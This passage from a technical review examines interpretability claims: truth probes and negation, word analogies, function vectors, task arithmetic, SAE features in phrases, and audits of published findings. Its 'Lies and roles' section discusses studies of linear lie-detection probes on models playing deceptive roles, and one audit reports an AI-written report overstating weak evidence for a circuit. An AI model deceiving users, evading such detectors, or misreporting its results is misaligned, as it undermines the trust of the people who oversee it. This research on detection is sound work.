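$$4\,(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P) = 4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The probe classifies negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, gets them backwards if $t_P$ is longer, and can't separate the true ones from the false ones if the two are equally long. CCS should reject $t_P$, because $\tau p$ is the same for a statement and its negation, so their probabilities would not sum to 1.

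Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from six topics, mainly in LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, and tested them on topics they had left out. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while the other did well on affirmative statements but was almost always wrong on negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones, as the formula predicts when the two vectors have similar lengths. Their full classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. To compare the directions, they centred each test set on its own average, which someone monitoring a single statement could not do.

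Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a sharper reversal in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, which by the formula means that $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Vicidomini also computed the main direction of variation between true and false sentences without labeling which ones were negated. This direction was almost parallel to $t_P$ (cosine 0.959) but had a cosine of only 0.157 with $t_G$, so a method that picks the most prominent direction would have found the one that fails on negated statements.

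### Is it the model, the probe or the layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure more to the model than to the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts, across six topics and eight Llama models. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In most models, the kind of probe made little difference.

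But Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe that ranks a true statement above a false one 51% of the time would pass, even though it would be useless for detecting falsehoods. In a separate experiment, they trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and the difference-of-means probe scored 0.58 on new statements from the same dataset, which would also have counted as a success. If a model's scores scatter around chance, it could easily pass on three or four of six topics. The largest model's success on all six is harder to attribute to chance, but a higher pass mark would show more clearly whether larger models do better.

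Bao and colleagues also tested only one layer per model, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

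The lengths of the two vectors change with depth as the formula requires. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as a transitional stage. Their description of the early probes as detecting whether a sentence is negated can't be quite right, because every training sentence was affirmative and a negation detector would have scored 0.5 on them. It is more likely that the early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and that later layers compute how "not" changes the claim.

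So a probe's failure on negated statements may be weak evidence about the model as a whole. In the 8-billion-parameter model, moving the probe a few layers changes the result from reliably wrong to mostly right. Larger models might do better in Bao and colleagues' test partly because the chosen layer lies further along in this process. Depth doesn't explain everything, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last eight layers of an older model. Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

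### Lies and roles

Truth probes matter in practice mainly because they might catch a model lying, and several groups tested that use in 2026. A model's role can create the same ambiguity as a negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a game in which the model's role determines whether the required answer is the true one. For an ally, the two are the same, so a probe trained only on allies can't tell them apart. These probes tracked the truth in middle layers and inverted in later ones. This is the opposite order from negated sentences, perhaps because the last layers prepare the model's answer. On the model's own responses, the probes did not rank actual lies consistently.

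Including negated statements in the training data doesn't solve this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight linear probes on a model playing personas that contradict the facts. One probe was trained on both affirmative and negated statements, as Bürger and colleagues recommend. These were bare sentences, so the probe might perform poorly in a chat, and the researchers built another version for chats.

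Another method is to ask the model a follow-up question and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82 for the question "Did you lie in the last message?" Two versions that asked whether the answer was honest or truthful scored 0.79. The opposite wording lowered accuracy only slightly on average, though the best version varied between models. But the researchers trained a new probe for each wording, so each probe could learn separately whether "yes" meant a lie. A real negation check would apply the probe trained on "Did you lie?" unchanged to the answers to "Were you being honest?" and test whether it still picked out the same lies.

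The test also depends on how the negations are worded. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes training data in which "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" has several opposites, including "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon", which makes it harder for a probe to rely on the word "not". However, both sentences would be false if water were made of helium, so their probabilities need not sum to 1. Only a strict negation, such as "Water is not composed of hydrogen and oxygen", gives an exact equation to test.

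## Composing tasks, relations and phrases

The claim tested by a composition check includes the rule for combining the parts. The rule may be to add them, as with word analogies, or to apply one map after another, as with relations such as "capital of".

### Word analogies

The claim that king − man + woman gives "queen" became well known through *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). In general, if $a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to $b^*$, the prediction is

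$$b + (a^* - a) \approx b^* ,$$

and the method's answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the left side. The difference $a^* - a$ is the offset.

Most word-analogy studies exclude the three input words as possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed them in tests of 14 kinds of analogy. The closest word was then $b$ ("king" in king − man + woman) in 93% of cases and $a^*$ ("woman") in another 5%.

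With the input words excluded, the method was right more than half the time, but so is a much lazier method on some analogies. Linzen ignored the offset and simply answered with the nearest neighbour of $b$. These are the averages for three sets of word vectors, which differ in how many neighbouring words the training took into account:

| Words on each side | Full analogy | Nearest neighbour of $b$ | Difference |
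|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 42 points |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 33 points |

The vectors with the lowest accuracy give the strongest evidence for consistent offsets. For plurals in the middle row, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. Reversing the analogies, from $a^*$ to $a$, only changes the offset's sign, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals.

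This is less damaging to the idea of a shared direction than it looks, because the literal test is very strict. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and that the offsets $a^*-a$ and $b^*-b$ are equally long. Then $b + (a^*-a)$ is closer to $b^*$ than to $b$ only if

$$(a^*-a)\cdot(b^*-b) > \tfrac12\lVert b^*-b\rVert^2 ,$$

which means that the cosine between the two offsets must exceed 0.5. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived an equivalent condition and measured the offsets for 40 relations. The cosines were generally positive but too small to pass.

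The offsets from countries to their capitals can have a positive cosine just because country names lie in one region and capitals in another. Even the offset from France to Beijing would then point roughly the same way. To test for this, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation and compared the true offsets with the shuffled ones. The true offsets were more parallel in several widely used sets of word vectors. These vectors therefore do encode some relations as directions, although the famous analogy test is a poor way to show it.

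Composition checks on language models need the same two baselines, the score with an ingredient left out and the score with the pairs shuffled. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) report that analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing work 47% of the time on Llama-2-7b's raw activations, and 80% of the time after a transformation built from attention heads that copy word meanings. The transformation clearly helps, but we can't tell how much of the 80% comes from a consistent offset without knowing how often the nearest neighbour of a word like "China" is already the right answer.

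### Adding vectors for tasks

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it will probably continue with "slow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a vector that represents the task. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, examples with shuffled answers, then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correct examples. They kept the ten heads for which this did most to restore the right answer. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Adding it at layer 9, with no examples in the prompt, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

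A function vector seems to trigger a procedure that later layers carry out, and its effect drops sharply when a researcher adds it late in the network. It is not an offset between words, because no fixed offset can turn "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot". Adding such an offset twice would have to change nothing, which is only possible if the offset is zero.

To test composition, Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first, and predicted a fourth:

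$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}} .$$

The right answer for this list is "Paris". The equation expresses additivity in a 2×2 design that crosses position (first or last) with operation (copy or capital), much as Xu crosses personas with tasks. The table compares the accuracy of the composed vector with that of a vector extracted directly from examples of the compound task.

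| Operation on the last item | GPT-J, extracted / composed | Llama 2 13B, extracted / composed | Llama 2 70B, extracted / composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize | 64% / 76% | 63% / 70% | 93% / 95% |
| Capitalize first letter | 76% / 95% | 89% / 89% | 60% / 68% |
| Country to capital | 15% / 60% | 73% / 37% | 91% / 94% |
| Product to company | 30% / 41% | 44% / 60% | 34% / 34% |
| Singular to plural | 28% / 29% | 43% / 53% | 69% / 69% |
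| Present to past tense | 18% / 29% | 22% / 24% | 93% / 94% |
| Antonym | 2% / 7% | 26% / 17% | 43% / 47% |
| English to French | 16% / 6% | 32% / 12% | 13% / 17% |

In the largest model, the composed vector did at least as well as the extracted one on every task, but in the middle-sized model it lost half its accuracy on capitals.

These results are better evidence of whether composed vectors are useful than of whether the equation holds exactly. If it held exactly, the composed and extracted vectors would be identical and would score the same, so GPT-J's rise on capitals from 15% with the extracted vector to 60% with the composed one violates the equation just as a fall would. The composed vector is still useful, since GPT-J scored only 32% with ten examples in the prompt. On French, the largest model scored 17% with the composed vector and 13% with the extracted one, but 84% with ten examples.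 The composition rule didn't cause this failure, because even the directly extracted vector doesn't carry the task.

The composition results don't include the accuracy of the first-capital vector alone, which would be the equivalent of Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline. The last country in the list is the closest to the end of the prompt, so a general push towards capitals might already make GPT-J name that country's capital. If so, the two copying vectors contribute nothing, and the result doesn't show composition.

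Every compound task in this experiment also combines choosing an item with transforming it, and Todd and colleagues suspect that these two steps use separate mechanisms. Two transformations in a row are harder to represent as a sum, because addition ignores order. Adding ten to 7 and then doubling gives 34, while doubling first gives 24. But $v_f + v_g$ and $v_g + v_f$ are the same vector, so simple addition can't represent both orders.

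### A change of template

A vector that stands for a task should still work when the prompt's layout changes. Todd and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with 20 other layouts, varying the words and punctuation around the input. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. This gain of 34 points is about two thirds of the gain with the original layout, and it varied a good deal.

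Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a much larger test, with 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors in this test are differences of means between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, nine tasks worked well enough to include. Their average accuracy was 61% with a vector from the same template as the test and 56% with a vector from a different template. Switching to a different template's vector raised accuracy on plurals from 85% to 89% and lowered it on translation into Spanish from 83% to 66%.

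But the task is clear from templates such as "The opposite of {X} is" or "antonym({X}) =", even without a vector. The fairer measure is the gain over the same prompt without steering, which averaged 25 to 41 points across the six models when extraction and test used the same template. Nadaf also reports accuracy at the best dose and layer, which favours the vectors. The vectors do transfer, but the small drop between templates probably overstates how much they contribute after transfer. These vectors are also for single tasks, and a sum of three could be more fragile because a change of template might disturb each one differently.

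### Chaining relation maps

Maps can respect order where sums can't. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, modelled relations such as "plays the instrument" with a linear map plus a constant:

$$R(s) = \beta W s + b .$$

$s$ is the activation for a subject, say "Miles Davis", at an earlier layer, and $R(s)$ approximates the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". $W$ is the matrix of slopes, averaged over eight examples, and $\beta$ corrects for the tendency of $W$ to underestimate changes. For almost half of the 47 relations tested, the map predicted the same first token as GPT-J on more than 60% of new subjects. It did poorly on others, such as a company's CEO, even though GPT-J answered correctly. The word-analogy rule, which leaves out $W$ and adds only a constant, did worse than the full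 map.

If such maps compose, going from a landmark to its country and then to the capital should follow

$$R_2(R_1(s)) = W_2W_1 s + W_2b_1 + b_2 ,$$

with $\beta$ absorbed into each $W$. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this, though one may exist. The maps as Hernandez and colleagues define them don't fit end to end. The first one returns a last-layer activation that predicts the word "France", while the second needs the activation of a model that has just read "France" at an earlier layer. A researcher would have to fit a third map between the two, using countries outside the test.

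The noise floor would also be high. If two maps each agree with the model 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain should agree about 49% of the time even if the maps compose perfectly.

A chain would also need a baseline without the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) builds a general readout for subjects that has no information about the prompt's relation. Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, the higher this readout ranked the right answer, the better the relation's own linear map tended to work (correlation 0.74). Linear maps do best where the answer already stands out in the subject's activation, a new form of the problem Linzen raised.

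The closest existing experiment, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), tests whether models take the intermediate step at all. It uses two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author to the author's birth year. When Llama 3 3B could do both steps separately, it still failed the compound task in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest.

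Where the model succeeded, they looked for the intermediate answer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits at every layer. The English antonym appeared first when the task was to give a word's antonym in Spanish, but the director's name didn't appear when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. In most examples, the intermediate answer either clearly appeared or clearly didn't.

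They then fitted a single offset for each task, directly from the input to the final answer. The intermediate answer was less visible in tasks where this offset fitted better, and the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in visibility between tasks. This result is based on 12 tasks, three of which involve antonyms in different languages, but four other models gave similar results. The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in another form, though a second decoding method gave results consistent with it.

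A failed chain of relation maps would therefore be ambiguous, because both maps could accurately describe the single steps while the model goes directly from film to year. The claim tested must be that the model computes the compound in two steps, not just that it can perform each step.

### Adding and subtracting changes to the weights

In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues applied the same algebra to a model's weights. Their task vector is the change that fine-tuning, or further training on one task, makes to the weights:

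$$\delta = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} .$$

Adding two such changes to the original weights should produce a model that can do both tasks, and subtracting one should remove the ability to do its task. The changes should also follow an analogy rule. For example, the change for summarizing legal texts should equal the change for summarizing news, minus the one for translating news, plus the one for translating legal texts.

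The second-order formula for steering vectors also applies to changes in the weights. If $H$ is the curvature of the readout with respect to the weights, the interaction between two changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ is about $\delta_1^\top H\,\delta_2$. Here too, passing the check counts only if the changes tested are as large as the ones people use.

Task arithmetic requires models that start from the same weights. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, extended it to different models that match images with text. They record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between a fixed set of images and a fixed set of captions, rather than how it changes the weights, so the resulting table of numbers has the same shape for every model. They then solve for a matrix $A$ such that replacing each image vector $f$ in another model with $(I + \alpha A)f$ reproduces those changes, where $\alpha$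 sets the strength. They combine tasks by adding the matrices.

Across eight tasks and six families of models, adding two tasks learned by two other models raised accuracy by 18.1 points on one task and 11.6 on the other. It lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition test used as a control. Subtracting a task lowered accuracy on that task by 35.2 points and on the control by 4.5. Random tables of the same size transferred nothing, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

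The gains were 80% and 74% of what the receiving model got from its own fine-tuning records. This comparison measures transfer between models, not additivity. An additivity check would compare each task's gain when both matrices are present with its gain when only one is. It would also have to use accuracy or something close to it, because a check on the image vectors before the final rescaling could not fail. Matrix multiplication guarantees that the shift from $A_1 + A_2$ equals the sum of the separate shifts for every image.

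### Yellow shovels

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If SAE features correspond to concepts, the features active on "shovel" should therefore stay active on "yellow shovel", and some features for yellow should also become active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this prediction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

They first confirmed that an SAE can pass this test. They built artificial activations by summing known directions, up to 100 in 50 dimensions, and trained SAEs on the sums. They then compared the features active for the sum of two directions with the features active for either one alone. The overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It was also high with 5,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, as long as the SAE had enough features.

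For real text, they put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives to each. They looked only at the noun's own tokens and measured

$$\text{lost-feature rate} = \frac{\text{features active for the noun alone but not in the phrase}}{\text{features active for the noun alone}} .$$

The predicted rate is near zero, but the observed rate was typically between 20% and 60% across eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one adjective removed about half the features in the deeper layers, and adding four more raised that share by roughly 20 percentage points.

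A top-$k$ SAE cannot pass this test because it keeps exactly $k$ features active at each token, so every feature that "yellow" adds must displace one that was active for "shovel". If $k$ is 32 and the adjective adds eight features, 25% of the features for "shovel" are lost, regardless of the language model. Bolik and colleagues point this out, and they use top-$k$ SAEs for GPT-2. Their SAEs for the Gemma models let the number of active features vary, but those SAEs lost features too.

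Interference is one possible cause, since adding yellow could accidentally push a shovel feature below its threshold. To estimate the size of this effect, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of SAE directions to the activation for the noun. In the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights caused losses comparable to those from real adjectives in the early and middle layers, but only the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. The mixtures were very large perturbations, as large as the activation, so they may exaggerate the interference from one adjective.

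Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" replaces the general one. The Gemma SAEs were trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, yet their losses were similar to those of other SAEs. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the language models also differed in this comparison.

Many of the losses are fairly mild. In the smallest Gemma model, up to about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Of these, around 80% were close to zero at the noun and few were strongly negative. In Mistral, almost all were negative. The rate gives equal weight to a feature that drops from just above its threshold to just below it and one that goes from strongly active to inactive. Weighting each feature by its original strength would distinguish these cases.

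Bolik and colleagues don't report how many features a nonsense word would remove. This control matters because any inserted word moves the noun to a later position and changes what comes before it. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, but this could be because the noun no longer directly follows "a" just as well as because its meaning changed. Without the control, it is hard to say how much of the 20–60% loss is evidence against composition.

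The adjectives, which described colour, size and condition, also matter, because a broken shovel might reasonably lose a feature for digging. A failure here does not show that the model itself stores phrases non-additively, because the SAE's thresholds also affect which features count as active. Comparing the activations for "yellow shovel", "yellow object", "shovel" and "object" would test storage directly.

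Some compounds should fail an additivity check because their meaning is not the sum of their parts. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". In an ordinary SAE, "star" and "coffee" produce the same sum whether the text is about the company or about drinking coffee under the stars. The SAE can distinguish the two only by giving Starbucks its own feature, which hides any connection to the parts.

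Their alternative adds products of feature strengths to the sum. For two features with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the reconstruction becomes

$$z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + z_1z_2\,d_{12} ,$$

where $d_{12}$ is a direction that appears only when both features are active. This is an interaction term built into the SAE. (The full version also has products of three.) Across four language models, it improved the classification of text from feature strengths by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often two features occur together (0.06), so they are not simply a record of common pairs.

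Product terms make the union prediction easier to satisfy, since "shovel" and "yellow" can both stay active while $d_{12}$ represents what is specific to the combination. They don't guarantee it, because the SAE's encoder, which determines which features are active, has the same form as before.

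## How often published findings have failed

Nobody seems to have run algebraic checks on a sample of published interpretability claims, so the share that would fail is unknown. The available evidence comes from experiments that each checked a few claims, and from audits that covered many papers but measured something other than algebraic consistency.

### Counting the failures so far

The table lists the clearest experiments from the previous five sections. "Full set" means the share covers every case in a defined set. "Picked" means the researchers chose the cases because they expected to find something interesting in them.

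| Source and claim | Check | Unit | Pass mark | Share failing | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: effects of SAE features add | Additivity | Model, layer and task | No variation left unexplained | 57 of 57 | Full set |
| Feng and colleagues: effects of an inventive and a nervous vector add | Additivity | Trait score | Interaction within noise | 0 of 3 | Picked |
| Gong and colleagues: effects of name movers and backups add | Additivity | Pair of head groups | Interaction near zero | 1 of 1 | Picked |
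| Pinto: effects in chat and in agents are proportional to dose | Scaling | Scorable model and task | Ratio constant within noise | 4 of 5 | Full set |
| Bas and Novak: more steering gives more of the trait | Scaling | Behaviour | Score never falls with dose | Most of 50 | Full set |
| Coding vectors: the average of several also produces code | Averaging | Number averaged (3 and 20) | Model writes code | 2 of 2 | Picked |
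| Braun and colleagues: steering shifts answers the intended way | Negation, sign only | Test question | Right direction | About a third | Full set |
| Torop and colleagues: vectors that detect a concept promote it | Negation, sign only | Head in Gemma with a strong effect | Right direction | 85 of 180 | Full set |
| Bao and colleagues: truth probes work on negated statements | Negation, in text | Topic | AUROC above 0.5 | 0 to 6 of 6, by model | Full set |
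| Linzen: the analogy rule gives the right word | Composition | Analogy | Right word closest, input words allowed | At least 98% | Full set |
| Todd and colleagues: vectors for tasks combine | Composition | Task and model | At least as accurate as the extracted vector | 4 of 24 | Full set |
| Bolik and colleagues: a noun's features stay active in a phrase | Composition | Feature active on the noun | Still active | Typically 20–60% | Full set |

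Averaging the shares would be meaningless because the units differ. Testing a thousand features in one model is still a test of only one model. The table omits the experiments on combined writing styles and film directors because they lack conditions that an additivity check needs.

The full-set rows give rates only for the sets they cover. A third of questions moved the wrong way in 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat, but we can't infer from this what share of published steering vectors fail. The picked rows show only that a failure or a success can happen. Torop and colleagues also selected their 45 inverted vectors, so the table uses their count for Gemma instead.

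Few of these rows report a test of somebody else's published finding. In most, the researchers tested a prediction they had derived for that purpose. Three well-known findings were checked independently. The word-analogy rule and the circuit for completing sentences with a name each held up in part, while the CCS truth probe did badly on LLaMA. People re-examined these three because they were famous, so the results don't show that published findings usually fail.

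### How the pass mark changes the rate

The nervousness vector from Feng and colleagues fails two versions of the scaling check and passes a third. It raised the judge's score by 32.6 points at dose 1 and by 83.8 at dose 2, and lowered it by 6.4 at dose −1. It fails if the effect must be exactly proportional to the dose, which would mean a rise of 65.2 points at dose 2. It also fails if the check allows for noise, because noise could explain only a few points of the 18.6-point difference. It passes if the effect only needs the right sign, since every positive dose raised the score and the negative dose lowered it.

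Changing the mark has a similar effect on whole sets of results.

| Source | Strict mark | Failing | Looser mark | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen | Right word closest, input words allowed | At least 98% | Right word closest, input words excluded | 40–47% |
| Ma and colleagues, main 18 medians | Nothing unexplained | 18 of 18 | At most 10% unexplained | 0 of 18 |
| Todd and colleagues | Same accuracy as the extracted vector | 21 of 24 | At least as accurate | 4 of 24 |
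| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, heads in a chain | Interaction is zero | 36 of 36 | Interaction has the sign the graph predicts | 0 of 36 |

The same experiment can therefore support "always fails" or "never fails", depending on how strict the pass mark is. A strict mark is still useful to someone who plans to predict a combined effect by adding two numbers, because they need to know that the sum is wrong even if its sign is right.

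Dose-response curves also show intermediate results. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports curves for five traits in a 35-billion-parameter model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with dose until the output collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium doses made performance worse and high doses produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour (asking the user) without replacing it. All five traits fail a test of exact proportionality over the tested range. Three fail the weaker test that the effect grows steadily up to some limit, and two fail the test that some dose produces a new behaviour. Probe accuracy did not predict the outcome, since the probe for risk calibration was more accurate than the one for deference.

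Some published percentages can be mistaken for failure rates. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the effects of two cues about a user, such as race and gender, add up. In three models, 68–85% of samples fell below the sum of the separate effects. But about half would fall below it even if the effects added exactly and the noise were symmetric. The average shortfall of 28–38% is more informative, and it would fail a 10% tolerance in every model. Another measure of interaction in the paper was close to zero. The paper explains that the two measures capture different things, so a census of failures would have to choose one beforehand.

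An additivity test depends on its baseline as much as its tolerance. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies two persona vectors at full strength and calls the pair constructive if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither loses more than 20 points compared with its own vector alone. A trait that drops from 95 to 76 passes. This criterion doesn't test additivity, because it leaves out each vector's effect on the other's trait, though it is sensible for checking that both traits are visible. The categories also overlap. If both traits drop from 90 to 60, the pair counts as both "dominant" (one trait stays above 50 while the other loses more than 20 points) and "destructive" (both lose more than 20).

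Even in a test of signs, the failure rate depends on which cases are counted. Inverted vectors make up 47% of the heads in Gemma with a strong effect in either direction, but only 16% of all candidate heads. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the predicted and actual signs of interventions on SAE features. It leaves out cases where the actual effect is zero and counts a prediction of zero as a disagreement. Both rules are defensible, and changing either could change the disagreement rate.

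### Audits of wording and assumptions

The closest thing to a census is *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which compares the strength of the wording with the strength of the evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers. It uses three levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Ablation belongs to the middle level. The paper places phrases such as "the circuit" and "encodes" at the top level, because readers can take them to mean that the mechanism is unique or that the model depends on it.

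By this measure, 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than their evidence supported (95% confidence interval 44–63%). The share was highest for papers on circuit discovery (64%) and lowest for applied work (35%). Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrases lowered the overall share to 47%. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with human oversight. When it repeated the task with a fixed automated prompt, the overall share fell to 41.9%.

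Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the figure as evidence that findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding was worded too strongly, yet several groups had replicated its results. They also recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, using published studies, code repositories and author corrections. Those records would help begin a count of failed findings, but the part of their analysis script that tabulates replication is switched off.

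In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers they chose on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and probing. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support its causal conclusion. For example, an experiment that replaces a head's output supports a claim about that head's normal role only if the replacement doesn't activate some parallel pathway. None of the papers had a section listing such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None tested whether a core assumption was false, and three did a partial sensitivity analysis.

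Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, and again found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had such a section. A result of 0 out of 30 was therefore almost guaranteed. The evidence about full texts comes from the ten papers that Lin and Liu chose themselves.

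The coders also looked for papers that treat a successful validation score as proof of a cause, for instance by reporting a large ablation effect as if it established the mechanism. They found this in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling disagreements and in 26 under a permissive one. Under the strict rule, they found it in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of seven on activation patching, where earlier critiques may have made authors more careful. Agreement between the coders was modest, at 0.43 for this question and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu do not present any of these figures as estimates for the whole field.

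The audit suggests that authors seldom run tests that could refute their causal assumptions. It doesn't measure how often the claims would fail such tests. Whether a paper states its assumptions also doesn't determine whether its claims are correct.

### Audits that rerun the work

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduced an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running the code and applying a checklist. The agent evaluated 30 projects. People had written ten of them, and AI agents had produced the other 20, ten by replicating known results and ten by pursuing open questions. Eighty percent of the projects failed on coherence, and over 90% failed on reproducibility.

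These numbers are high partly because a project counts as failed if it fails any one item. On average, projects failed 27.3% of the consistency checks. If a project faced five such checks and failed each one independently at that rate, it would have an 80% chance of failing at least one. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. Many of the reproducibility failures were errors in loading models or matching array shapes, which the research agents often fixed a few steps later.

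"Consistency" here means that the evidence, code and written claims agree. The most common failure was a missing test of statistical significance. In one serious failure, an AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. None of the checks tested an algebraic relation between effects, so the 27.3% figure is not evidence about additivity or scaling.

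*Mechanist* (2026) has AI systems reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics. Its scores measure how reliably the AI systems work, so a low score might reflect a weak system rather than a weak paper.

Rerunning an analysis can also expose a faulty label. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an AI agent six circuit tasks that human researchers had already analysed. One published label described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, which is too low to say the head "usually" attends to it but could still be far above chance. They chose to examine this head because the agent had disagreed with its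 label, so the case can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong.

### A test of 950 concepts

The largest test of whether steering vectors represent concepts is Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, from a 2026 ICML workshop. Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, an SAE should break the vector down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts on Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four ways of making steering vectors at five layers, and counted a success if the matching feature was among the top 20.

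The success rate was at most 0.4% in any of the 20 combinations of method and layer, or about four concepts out of 950 if each combination covered them all. Choosing 20 features at random from an SAE with 16,384 would include the right one 0.12% of the time, or for about one concept in 950. After correction for the number of tests, none of the success rates was significantly above chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour the most but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped more with SAE features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax.

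The test compares the outputs of two tools, and either could be at fault, so the result does not establish a failure rate of 99.6%. The SAE may have no single feature for the concept, or the feature may have the wrong label. The decomposition may also be unreliable, since Mayne and colleagues found that an SAE can give nearly the same explanation for a steering vector as for a vector of zeros. A useful control would be to build a vector from a few known SAE features, scale it to the length of a typical steering vector, and measure how often the procedure recovers those features. If it rarely did, the 0.4% would mostly reflect the procedure's limitations.

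Whether steering vectors match SAE features matters to anyone who uses an SAE to explain what a vector does, but testing for a match isn't an algebraic check either. A vector could fail the test and still have effects that add, scale and reverse perfectly.
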